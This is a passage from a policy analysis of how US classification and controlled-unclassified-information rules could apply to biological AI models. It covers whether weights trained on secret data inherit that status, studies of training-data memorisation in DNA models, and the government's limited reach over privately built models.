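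A public table from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, covers defensive research on certain chemical agents and suggests how a guide might divide up a biological project. General facts, such as an agent's name and how it acts on the body, can be public, while the government's own toxicity data is controlled unclassified information. A guide for biological models could similarly separate published sequences from the government's own measurements, though a model's weights might combine the two.

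The closest public example of classified information about AI models comes from cybersecurity. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a June 2026 order classifies the government's process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities, but not the models themselves. Hickok objects that outside researchers will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Officials could do the same in biology by classifying a test of dangerous abilities and leaving the model itself open.

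A model cannot necessarily be published just because the guides don't cover it. The Department of Energy's *Classification Guidance*, part of an older order, warned staff that a fact is not unclassified merely because the relevant guide omits it. The department can fill a gap quickly by issuing a bulletin, a short guide on a narrow topic. The next full review, due in 2027, is an obvious opportunity to address model weights.

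### Three invented models

Suppose the Berkeley laboratory trains a model on public genomes to predict which soil bacteria will supply crops with nitrogen. An official should not classify this model. The government has the necessary control because it had the weights produced, and the department has officials with the authority to decide. But the model is unlikely to meet the other two conditions, because farming has only a distant connection to national defense and it is hard to name any damage that publishing the model would cause. The model is also basic research of the kind that section 1.7 protects from classification.

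The answer could change if testers found that the soil model was unexpectedly good at predicting how human pathogens resist drugs. The training data would still be public, but the official could now cite that capability as a reason to classify the model. The official would then ask whether other public models could do the same and whether Berkeley had already posted the weights.

The second model is a harder case. The Pentagon pays Livermore to measure how millions of antibodies bind to variants of a dangerous virus, and Livermore uses the unpublished results to train a model that designs better antibodies. The government controls the weights, and the work is clearly enough connected to defense to fall under entry (e). Entry (h) fits less well because the purpose is to treat a disease, not to develop a weapon.

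The decision then depends on whether disclosing the model could damage national security. Neither military funding nor unpublished measurements are enough to show that it could. GUIDE researchers have openly published antibody designs and a scan of the mutations that defeat an antibody, so an official would have to explain why this model is different. A good reason would be that it reveals how to get past the only drug available to troops. If the virus is common and several drugs work against it, there is probably enough doubt about the damage that the official must leave the model unclassified.

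Livermore might also be able to split the project. The order encourages staff to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum so that they can release the rest. The laboratory could publish a general antibody model and withhold only the extra weights from fine-tuning on the sensitive virus. It would also be easy to choose a declassification event, such as the approval of a second drug that works in a different way.

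For the third model, suppose intelligence analysts have scored 200 pathogens on how likely foreign weapons programmes are to be working on them, and the scores are classified Secret. A laboratory fine-tunes a public genome model on these scores so that it can rank newly discovered microbes by how worrying they are. Anyone with the weights could enter the 200 pathogens' genomes and get back something close to the analysts' scores.

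This model could meet all four conditions. The government controls the weights, and the scores concern both intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. An official could describe the damage from disclosure, since a foreign government could learn which of its programmes the United States had noticed and perhaps work out who had informed on them. The bar on classifying basic research would not apply, because the model was fine-tuned specifically for national security. An official could therefore classify these weights in their own right, without first deciding whether they inherit the scores' classification status. The genome model that the laboratory started from would remain public.

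## Whether a model inherits the status of its training data

An official could classify the last of those three models directly because its purpose and the harm from releasing it were clear. Most models that a laboratory trains on classified data won't be classified individually like this. Few officials can make original classification decisions, and laboratory staff usually mark new material by carrying over an existing decision. So it matters whether training on classified data automatically makes the weights classified. Neither the executive order nor the main federal guidance on AI and classified information answers this question.

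### Carrying a marking over to new material

Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, derivative classification happens when someone uses classified information in new material, by including it, rewording it or producing it "in new form", and gives that material the same marking as the source. Examples include summarising a Secret report in an email, or turning a Secret table into a graph, and marking the result Secret. The definition excludes plain copying, presumably because a copy is still the same information.

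A contractor's employee at Livermore must mark a model Secret if it restates Secret information, even if the employee lacks original classification authority. The employee needs training every two years and must list the sources of the classified information. If the sources have different declassification dates, the latest date applies. For example, if a model inherited its status from 40 documents, 39 due for declassification in 2030 and one in 2049, it would stay classified until 2049.

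An embedding, the list of numbers that a model calculates from an input sequence, clearly holds classified information "in new form" if the sequence is classified. According to *Is a Win–Win possible?*, a paper on privacy in genome models, an attacker can use embeddings to infer individual DNA letters of the original sequence. The embedding is therefore close to a translation of the sequence and should carry the same marking. Weights are a harder case, because training blends thousands or billions of sequences into one set of numbers.

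Suppose a laboratory has measured an enzyme's activity at ten temperatures, and all ten results are secret. If a scientist fits a straight line to them, the line is defined by two numbers, a slope and an intercept. Countless other sets of ten results would give the same line, so no one can work out the originals from it. If the scientist instead fits a curve with ten adjustable numbers, the curve can pass exactly through all ten points. Anyone with that curve can then put in the ten temperatures and read off the secret results.

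Both scientists used the same data, but only the curve reproduces it. The line might still be secret if a classification guide lists the rate at which the enzyme loses activity as Secret, because the slope reveals that rate.

A foundation model has billions of adjustable numbers, enough that it can store individual examples from its training data, although good training pushes it towards the general pattern. Only testing can show how much of the data it has kept.

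The order also requires agencies to show which portions of a document are classified and which are not. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on reducing word-for-word copying by language models, notes that sensitive information is spread across a model's weights, which makes it hard to remove. A laboratory can't mark one block of weights Secret and publish the rest, as it could with the paragraphs of a report.

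### Public data that adds up to a secret

The order's rule on compilations deals with models trained only on unclassified data. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that new information meets the usual tests for classification. For example, 300 hospitals might each publish how much of an antitoxin they keep. One hospital's figure matters little, but the full list could show which regions would run out first in an attack.

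A model could do something similar. If 300 papers each describe one change to a protein, a model trained on them might predict the effect of combinations that none of the papers covers. Training is meant to find such relationships, so a model may reveal more than the same papers would together.

The wording of the rule still fits a dataset better than a model, because the order defines a compilation as an aggregation of existing unclassified items, while weights are new numbers calculated from the items. But an official has little reason to argue about this. The new information a compilation reveals must meet the same four conditions as any other information, so the official could classify the weights directly. The rule matters more to the staff who assemble training data, because they cannot assume a collection is unclassified just because every item in it is. If every item is public, a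 university could assemble the same collection, and the order would not cover the university's copy.

### Inheritance or testing

There are two main positions on how to classify weights trained on classified data. On the inheritance view, the weights take the highest classification of any of the data, because nobody can show what the weights retain. On the testing view, their classification should depend on what people can extract from them, either pieces of the data or an ability that would itself damage national security.

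Inheritance is easy to apply because a laboratory only has to know what data went into the model. It is also cautious, and a laboratory can relax a cautious decision later but cannot recall weights it has released. The weapons laboratories already lean toward this approach with Chandler, their shared language model, whose weights they exchanged only after signing an agreement. Inheritance also carries less personal risk for the people making the decision. The order allows sanctions both for negligent disclosure and for classifying information in breach of the rules, but a leak is far easier to notice than unnecessary secrecy.

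Derivative classification applies to information that is already classified, but a model could train on classified data without keeping any of it in recoverable form. The order also forbids classification that would "prevent or delay" the release of information that needs no protection. Inheritance also has no obvious limit. A single Confidential memo among a million public documents would make a model classified, and the same reasoning would apply to weights made by averaging that model's with another laboratory's, or to a second model trained on its outputs.

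The testing view is closer to the order's wording, but testing takes more work, and it can prove that a model leaks but not that it doesn't. Judging a model by its abilities also requires a different legal step, because derivative classification only carries over existing decisions. A newly discovered ability needs an original decision or a classification guide that already covers it. A guide could state, for example, that a model is Secret if it predicts resistance to a stockpiled drug better than the best public model. Laboratory staff could then apply that entry themselves.

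Officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but this rule does not clearly favour either side. When the training data is secret, an official has already decided that it needs protection, and the doubt is about whether the weights still contain it. To get an answer, an agency head or the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, can ask the attorney general, who must then interpret the order.

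### What DNA models retain

*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four DNA models memorised random sequences planted in their training data. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary sequences of 256 letters, plus 100 random sequences of 64 letters, some included once and others 5, 10 or 20 times. Random letters follow no biological pattern, so a model that can complete them has almost certainly memorised them.

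The team checked how many planted sequences it could recover from each model. It also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that guesses DNA letters at random has a perplexity of 4. The table's last column is the perplexity on unseen sequences divided by the perplexity on planted ones, so a figure above 1 is a sign of memorisation. The ranges cover four datasets, three of real DNA and one of synthetic.

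| Model | Number of weights | Recovered after 20 copies | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM, built for the study | 13 million | 88–100% | 1.00–1.02 |
| HyenaDNA | 14 million | 18–40% | 0.53–0.96 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15% | 1.51–1.61 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 69–100% | 1.29–1.53 |

With the real DNA, the team recovered every planted sequence from Evo, including those that appeared only once in training. From the smallest model, the team recovered about 8–12% of the sequences that appeared once in training and nearly all of those that appeared 20 times.

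The two measures give sharply conflicting results. A laboratory that only tried to recover sequences might have cleared DNABERT-2, which has the strongest sign of memorisation on the perplexity measure, while one that only measured perplexity would have cleared SimpleDNALM, from which almost all the sequences could be recovered. In a third test, the team tried to tell whether a particular sequence had been in the training data. Given one sequence that was and one that was not, an attacker would correctly pick the training sequence 70–79% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are good evidence for the inheritance view, because a clean result on one test does little to predict the results of the others.

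Evo's result is particularly relevant to national laboratories. The team fine-tuned the model with a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even this small addition was enough for the model to reproduce all the planted sequences. The training sets were deliberately small, because earlier research had found that models leak most under that condition. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public model on a few thousand secret measurements would also be using a small training set.

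Leaks look much rarer in a model trained on an enormous dataset. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the released 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, a later model with a training collection of more than 8.8 trillion DNA letters. They aimed to generate about 2.7 million sequences of 5,000 letters each, and flagged 888 groups of similar outputs as possible leaks. In 85 groups, or 9.6%, at least 500 letters matched a training record almost exactly. The longest matches covered all 5,000 letters. Only 22 groups passed a stricter check, which required a match with a single record and excluded repetitive DNA.

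Even some of those 22 may not have been memorised. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model can reproduce a training sequence by following the pattern its relatives share. Mao and colleagues removed the matches that close relatives in their own starting material could explain. This left 11 of the 22, and a stricter cut-off left four, which came from only two places in the training data.

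Mao and colleagues could confirm their matches because Evo 2's training data is public. About nine in ten of the possible leaks had no 500-letter match in the records they checked, and someone without the secret data would struggle to tell which leaks were real. A laboratory has its own data, so it could run this kind of check before releasing a model. Mao and colleagues suggest using their method to audit models trained on restricted sequences.

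Patterns shared by related sequences also complicate the testing view. A model trained only on public sequences related to a classified one might produce a sequence that matches it. The model would have inherited no classified status from its training data, but its output could do as much damage as the classified sequence.

### How much is too much

A classification marking either applies or does not, but a model can memorise training data to any degree. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, loosely describes memorisation as a model assigning unusually high probability to specific sequences from its training data.

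Random guessing has a one-in-four chance of getting each letter of a secret 64-letter DNA sequence right, and a 1 in 4^64 chance, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38, of getting them all right. If a model gives each correct letter a probability of 0.98, the chance of producing the whole sequence is 0.98^64, or about 27%, and anyone who tries a few times will probably see it. At 0.5 per letter, the chance is about 1 in 1.8 × 10^19, which is far better than guessing, but in practice nobody would see the sequence by generating outputs at random. Whether such a sequence is "in" the weights depends on the threshold an official chooses, because the order gives none.

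Tests can also miss near copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested whether a language model further trained on its collection of Portuguese web text could continue documents word for word. In over 99% of samples, the model matched six words or fewer, about the same as the model it was built from. This supports the testing view, because further training on a large collection seems to have left little exact text in the model. But the count stops at the first different word, so a near-perfect copy with one early change would score almost nothing. According to the legal paper, memorised sequences are often close variants of the original. Missing near copies could matter even more for DNA, because two DNA sequences can differ at many positions and still encode the same protein.

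Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that the Pythia family of language models memorised some rare sequences without much repetition. A secret record that appears once in the data could therefore end up in the weights.

Nemecek and colleagues point to earlier research in which only one of the defences tested, differential privacy, gave a formal guarantee. It usually works by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

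P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

The developer chooses ε. At 0.1, adding a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At 8, the limit is almost 3,000-fold, so the guarantee is very weak. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less useful. Genomes add another problem because relatives have similar records, so removing one record does not remove all of its information.

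Differential privacy protects individual records but not the patterns across them. It suits a case where the secret is the genome of one sample that an intelligence agency obtained abroad. It would help much less if the secret were which kinds of mutation cause resistance to a drug, because the model is supposed to learn that.

### How data affects ability

Experiments that leave data out of training show that a model's abilities depend partly on what it was trained on. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Despite training on trillions of letters of other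 DNA, the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans (how well different versions of a virus function). Later training can restore some of the missing ability.

These results give some support to the idea that a model inherits the status of its training data. If secret data covers something that public data lacks, a model trained on it may well be able to do something that public models can't. But both developers removed whole categories of viruses from their training data, which is weak evidence about the effect of adding a few thousand secret measurements.

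A model can also be more or less dangerous than the classification of its training data suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what viruses do to matter more than sequences alone, but they treat this as a hypothesis and note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences only. If public sequences are enough, a rule that classifies models based on whether their training data is secret would miss a dangerous model. It could also classify a harmless one. For example, a dataset of soil bacteria might be Secret only because it shows where the military collected the samples, and a model trained on just the DNA might reveal nothing about those locations.

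A laboratory could run a similar experiment to decide how to classify its own model. It could fine-tune one copy with the secret data and another without it, then compare the two on the abilities that worry officials. If the scores were the same, the secret data probably added little ability, although the laboratory would still have to check for memorised sequences. This comparison is affordable for fine-tuning but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep weights trained on the most hazardous data inside a secured research environment.

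### Federal guidance on secret data and AI

The main federal guidance is the Information Security Oversight Office's Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026), dated 30 March 2026, which covers classified information and controlled unclassified information. Agency personnel may not enter either kind into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that does not meet the relevant security standards. ISOO also advises agencies to update their policies and to involve their information, security and classification staff before allowing such data on an AI system.

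The notice describes "open" AI systems, which may update their "internal parameters" in response to new information, and "closed" ones, which stay the same until a developer changes them. It does not specify the status of those parameters after they change, or whether a model trained on an approved classified network is itself classified. A laboratory could therefore follow every instruction in the notice and still not know how to mark the finished model's weights.

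The two categories could mislead someone worried about leaks. A closed system may still hold what it learned in training, even though it does not learn from its users. Mao and colleagues recovered training sequences from the released version of Evo 2, which has fixed weights.

The Pentagon is starting a pilot that uses AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If officials train such a tool on classified documents, they will also have to decide how to mark its weights.

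### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the companies' models could read classified material and answer questions about it, but could not be trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the report, which cites a US defense official. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

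Neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* mentions who would own the new weights or how officials would mark them. Ownership might not matter much under the executive order, because the government can also classify information that it controls or that someone produces for it.

Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if everyone in the department uses the same model, people could get information their clearance does not cover. An ordinary document system can prevent this by comparing each user's clearance with the marking on each file. A trained model has no separate files to check, and one answer may draw on both Secret and Top Secret material. The department could limit the model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but that would exclude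 many of its intended users. Alternatively, it could train a separate version for each clearance level, but that would cost more and would not keep people with the same clearance from getting information about each other's projects.

Running a model on a classified network is different from training it on classified data, and is already common. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May 2026 that eight companies' models had approval for networks that handle secret data. The department was also replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their military use, and a senior official said in September that about 90% of the move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department had trained Anthropic's models on classified data, it would also have had to decide what to do with the weights.

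Biology laboratories can often avoid the problem in the same way, by running a model on secret data without training it on that data. Suppose Livermore copies a public antibody model onto a classified network and uses it to score secret antibody designs. The scores may be classified, but the weights are the same ones anyone can download. However, this doesn't improve the model. If it is poor at predicting which antibodies will work, as current models often are, Livermore will want to fine-tune it on secret measurements, and will then have to decide how to mark the new version.

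## Controlled unclassified information as a middle course

Suppose Livermore fine-tunes its antibody model on measurements that are sensitive but not secret, and officials are too unsure what damage releasing the new weights would do to classify them. If the laboratory still doesn't want to post the weights online, it could hold them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which staff and outside partners can use without a security clearance. But a laboratory can't mark a model as CUI just because it seems dangerous. The marking needs a basis in a law, regulation or government-wide policy, and many biological models don't have one.

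### What makes information CUI

President Obama set up the system in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). Until then, agencies often invented their own labels for sensitive documents. A 2009 report found more than 100 such labels, many with no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*.

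The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). Unclassified information must pass two tests to be CUI:

1. The government created it or holds it, or someone else did so on the government's behalf.
2. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to control it, or specifically permits them to.

A national laboratory's model passes the first test, but a model that a company builds for itself does not. The second test is harder to pass. A law that says an agency "may" disclose certain information can be enough, because it implies that the agency may also withhold it. An agency's general power to make decisions and assess risks is not enough, so the Department of Energy could conclude that a model would help someone make a pathogen and still have no basis for marking the model.

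Agencies may use only the categories of controlled unclassified information (CUI) in a public registry, and may not put any other safeguarding or sharing controls on unclassified information. If there is significant doubt about whether something is CUI, they must not mark it as CUI.

Far more people can apply a CUI marking than can classify information. UCOR, a Department of Energy contractor, tells its staff that any federal or contractor employee can determine that an unclassified document contains CUI, provided the document meets a condition about where it originated. A scientist who trained a model could therefore mark it, but could not make the initial decision to classify it.

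Training on CUI, like training on classified data, raises the question of whether the weights inherit the data's status. The argument that they do so automatically is weaker for CUI because the rules are worded slightly differently. The CUI rules cover "re-use", which means incorporating, restating or paraphrasing controlled information in a new document. Derivative classification also covers generating information "in new form", the phrase that best describes what training does. If someone could extract the controlled measurements from the weights, the weights would probably still count as CUI, because the regulations define "document" to include data compilations from which people can obtain information.

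### Which categories could fit a biological model

AAU's *Current Security Control Regimes*, an overview from an association of research universities, counts more than 120 categories of controlled unclassified information. The National Archives, which keeps the registry, lists seven on nuclear matters and none named for pathogens, biological design or AI models. Despite their names, "DNA" is a law enforcement category and "Genetic Information" is about personal privacy.

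**Controlled Technical Information** is the best fit for defense work. An older version of the National Archives' *CUI Registry* defines it as technical information with a military or space application. If the Pentagon pays Livermore for a model that designs antibodies against a likely biological weapon, the weights probably qualify. A model for seasonal flu is a harder case, even if the Pentagon pays for it. Soldiers catch flu, but if that gave a model a military application, the category would cover most of medicine. The microbe models that Berkeley and its partners are building to make fuels and chemicals don't fit the definition.

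The **Export Controlled** category sounds broader, but it rests on export law, so a model can be marked under it only if an export rule covers that model. DoD's *Export Controlled* defines the category as information whose export could reasonably be expected to harm national security and nonproliferation objectives, including "dual use items", a description that many biological models might seem to match. A separate category covers export-controlled research. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page lists only one legal basis for it, a Commerce Department regulation on when research counts as intended for publication, so a sponsor's right to block a paper could affect whether a laboratory's model falls into this category.

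**Select-agent information** is a poor fit for most models. Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins whose holders must register with the government. The law governing them, quoted in the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*, bars agencies from releasing registration and transfer documents, or information derived from them, that would identify who has which agent. A model trained on a listed virus's genome contains no information about who holds the virus.

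Forensic models could be an exception. The U.S. Code requires a national database of registered holders and their agents, including information characterising the agents. If a laboratory trained a model on this database to trace an outbreak strain to its source, the model's answers could reveal the information the law protects. Even then, the CUI registry has no category named for select agents, so the laboratory would have to find a more general one based on this law.

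**Proprietary business information** covers confidential data from partners. If a brewing company gave a laboratory its fermentation records, the category would cover the records and any model weights that someone could use to recover them. But the category protects the company's commercial interests, so if the company agreed to publication, the laboratory could no longer use the category to withhold the model, even if the model was dangerous.

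The privacy categories are similarly limited. They could cover a model that had memorised patients' genomes, but they protect the patients and don't address what the model can do.

### Models that fit no category

The hypothetical soil model from Berkeley, which turned out to be good at predicting how human pathogens resist drugs, would fit no CUI category unless an export rule covered it. It has no military purpose and contains no company secrets or patient records. If officials also doubted that it met the tests for classification, they would have no marking to put on it. Berkeley could decide not to post the weights, but the department could not impose CUI rules on a university that received a copy.

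The White House could fill this gap without Congress. A new category can rest on a government-wide policy, and under the 2010 order, the National Archives may not reject information that has a proper legal basis. A policy might permit agencies to control any government model that scores higher than the best open-weight model on a named test of dangerous abilities. That would be specific enough to support a new category, but a general instruction to "manage biological risks" probably would not be.

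New categories can appear quickly. The change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry* records nine provisional ones on a single day in September 2018. But it records no new category since April 2020 and no change since September 2022, before most of today's biological foundation models existed.

Nuclear work already has its own middle level of this kind, but biology has nothing similar. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information has its own regulation, and the Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) states that documents with this marking need no other CUI marking.

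### Who can use a controlled model

Access to CUI depends mainly on whether it furthers a "lawful government purpose", meaning any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of other bodies, such as state governments. Agencies are supposed to share CUI when a request meets this test and no other restriction applies. A graduate student working on a Livermore project could use a controlled model without a clearance. A biologist who was curious about the model, or wanted to check its published results independently, would have a much weaker claim.

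An agency can narrow access further only with limits listed in the registry. If it still has significant doubt about a limit after checking its policy, it should not apply that limit. The Pentagon also uses distribution statements, a separate marking that controls who may receive a technical document (Petronella Technology Group, *What Is CUI?*). Statement A allows public release. Others restrict a document to particular groups, such as government agencies and their contractors (C) or the Department of Defense alone (E). A vaccine researcher at a civilian agency might have a lawful purpose for using an antibody model but be unable to get it because the Pentagon had chosen statement E.

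Physical security requirements are fairly light. Staff must keep CUI under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked door. The computer rules are stricter and depend on whose computer it is. A system that a contractor runs on the government's behalf, as Livermore does, must meet federal security standards. A university's own computing cluster must normally meet a different standard, NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for organisations outside the government. Under ISOO's March 2026 notice, AI systems must meet the same standards.

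The Department of Energy adopted its own CUI order, *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information* (Hamilton, 2022), in February 2022. The order replaced the department's older rules on "Official Use Only" information and includes requirements for contractors. The change has been slow. UCOR set 1 September 2026 as its date for switching to the new system, more than four years after the department's order and almost 16 years after President Obama's.

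Laboratories also differ in how much they have used such labels. Berkeley Lab stated in a note on the older rules that it did not create Official Use Only information, so only two sections of the department's manual applied to it. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* now lists the CUI order among its directives. A scientist at Berkeley may have much less experience deciding whether to mark a model than one at Livermore.

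### Changing security rules for contractors

Outside partners have faced changing rules in 2026. The Pentagon had planned to make contractors that handle CUI pass an outside security assessment from 10 November, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. It suspended that deadline on 13 July, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Contractors must still meet the security standard, but most can assess themselves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

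A rule proposed in June would apply to contractors across the government. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) explains that agencies would have to list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, and contractors would generally have to protect only what was on the list. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a security incident, up from eight in an earlier draft, and would have to follow the newer Revision 3 of the NIST standard, which the Pentagon also intends to adopt.

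For a biology project, the form could be the most useful part because it would require an agency to state at the start whether it considers the measurements, the weights or the model's outputs CUI. A small company would then know before agreeing to do the work whether it needed a secure computing cluster.

Failing to meet federal cybersecurity requirements can be expensive. In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors accused of such failures, although the government's allegations did not identify any specific attack or breach (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). A university might reasonably decide that a controlled model is not worth the legal risk. Universities have already asked the Pentagon for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance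 experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026).

### Freedom of information requests

A CUI marking does not let an agency refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has to decide from the content of the information whether one of the act's exemptions applies. It also cannot use the act as its legal basis for marking something CUI.

Suppose a journalist requested the weights of three controlled models. The agency could use the exemption for confidential business information for a model that contained a company's trade secrets. It could cite the select-agent law, which expressly bars disclosure under the act, for the forensic model that traced outbreak strains. But if the third model was CUI only because a new White House policy permitted agencies to control dangerous models, the agency might have no exemption. The White House can create a CUI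 category through policy, but only Congress can add an exemption to the act. A policy would therefore let agencies control how their partners handled a dangerous model, but might not stop the public from obtaining it.

An agency that releases CUI to one requester may have to keep controlling its own copy, because such a release does not always count as making the information public. Continued control might make sense for one patient's records, but it would do little to protect model weights that the requester could post online.

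### The precedent for chemical agents

FEMA's table on chemical agents is the closest available model for biology. It treats general facts as public and the government's own research data as CUI. For some properties, a rough description can be public while the precise measurement is CUI. Advice on detection, protection and treatment is also public, but the government's research data on its defensive capabilities is controlled, so doctors and emergency crews can learn what to do without seeing the research behind it.

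The table matches its CUI column to distribution statements B to E. This suggests that the legal basis is probably the information's military use. If so, the approach would be easier to copy for a Pentagon biology project than for one that the Department of Energy funds itself.

A web search found no published equivalent for biology. The model weights would be the difficult part of a biological version, because a model can estimate the government's controlled measurements from public sequences.

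The table's distinction between rough and precise information could help. Suppose that when two laboratories measure how strongly the same antibody binds to a virus, their results usually differ by about 20%. If a model predicts the government's unpublished results to within 25%, publishing the model is almost the same as publishing the measurements. If its predictions are usually wrong by a factor of ten, it gives only a rough idea of the results, and the case for release is much stronger.

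The chemical rule may not work as well for biology, for two reasons. First, universities and drug companies constantly measure how viruses mutate, and the CUI rules don't cover data they produce for themselves. Controlling the government's measurements would therefore protect less than it does for unusual chemical agents, which few civilians study. Second, biologists working for the government already publish some of this data, as the GUIDE team did with its scan of mutations that defeat an antibody. A rule that treated all such measurements as CUI would have kept that scan out of a journal, even though it was about a common virus and a drug that people needed.

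### Over-marking and end dates

The main criticism of CUI is overuse. Marking a file takes little effort, and an employee is more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for an unnecessary label. The regulations do treat marking ineligible information as misuse, and they ban marking information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a marking, anonymously if they wish, and can take the dispute to ISOO if they disagree with the agency's response. As with classification, this process doesn't help outside scientists who have never seen the model.

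There is good evidence of over-marking in defense contracting. DefenseScoop reported that industry told the Pentagon's technology office that "inconsistent" CUI marking was causing "operational friction". MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that small contractors made the same complaint to a House subcommittee on 18 November. One five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment. A machine shop owner said that contractors can't remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing, because suppliers need those details to do the work. Biology laboratories would have the same problem with a model's weights.

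The other common complaint is that CUI has no clear end date. Classification normally ends after 10 to 25 years, but the CUI rules set no maximum. The 2016 regulations require agencies to give a date or event for ending control only "where feasible". In Notice 2026-07, issued on 2 September, ISOO (2026) told agencies to include a specific date or event with all CUI. This is an improvement, but the notice sets no maximum and didn't amend the regulations, so an agency could still argue that choosing a date was not feasible.

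If an agency chooses an event instead of a date, the regulations require one that any authorised user can foresee and verify. "When an open-weight model matches the model's score on this public benchmark" would qualify, but "when the model is no longer sensitive" would not.

Supporters of CUI can reply that it lets outside partners keep working on a model. If Livermore classified its antibody model, a partner company or university could use it only through staff with clearances, working on approved computers. Under CUI, the partner could keep testing antibodies and improving the model with its existing staff, as long as its computers met the security standard for CUI. This matters because good measurements are scarce and much of the laboratory work happens outside the government.

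The reply is convincing for models that would otherwise be classified, but not for those that would otherwise be published. A laboratory might restrict models of the second kind because CUI is so much easier to apply. The contractors at the November hearing suggested reducing the cost by letting suppliers work with sensitive information in secure online environments instead of building their own. A laboratory could similarly let partners submit sequences to a controlled model and receive predictions without giving them the weights.

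## What the government can do about privately developed models

Information must have some link to the government to be classified or marked as CUI. If a start-up uses its own money and computers to train a protein model on public sequences, no official can classify the model or mark it as CUI, even if it is very good at predicting which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. The government would have to use other powers, most of which it designed for different purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two commercial AI models offline by stretching one of these powers.

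### Why classification stops at private work

The start-up's model does not meet the requirement of government ownership, control or production in Executive Order 13526, the classification order. The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated this model.

Congress could go further than the president, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act, which protects nuclear secrets even in private hands. The First Amendment would then be an obstacle. Scientific papers are speech, and the government would probably need a court order to stop a biologist from publishing one. Judges rarely grant such orders. The government got one in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine with an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating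 AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

A private developer can also bring a model within the order's reach by working with the government:

- **Contracts.** If the Pentagon pays the start-up to build a model, the start-up produces the weights for the government, and an official can classify them if they meet the other conditions.
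- **Grants.** The order mentions grantees among the people who might produce information that needs classifying, so a university's grant does not put its model out of reach. But a presidential directive from 1985, NSDD-189, tells agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award the money. An agency that funded an open project and changed its mind at the end would be in a weak position.
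- **Shared data.** If a laboratory gives the start-up secret measurements, the start-up's staff need clearances, and any version of the model trained on those measurements raises the question of inheritance. Public data has no such effect. A company that downloads genomes from a government database owes the government nothing for them.
- **Joint work.** When company and laboratory scientists train a model together, the laboratory's share of the work is done for the government. The partners can agree that the company will own the weights, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the order also covers information the government doesn't own.

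A company that wants to keep a commercial model free of these restrictions should train it separately from the joint model, without the laboratory's data or staff.

### Secrecy orders on patents

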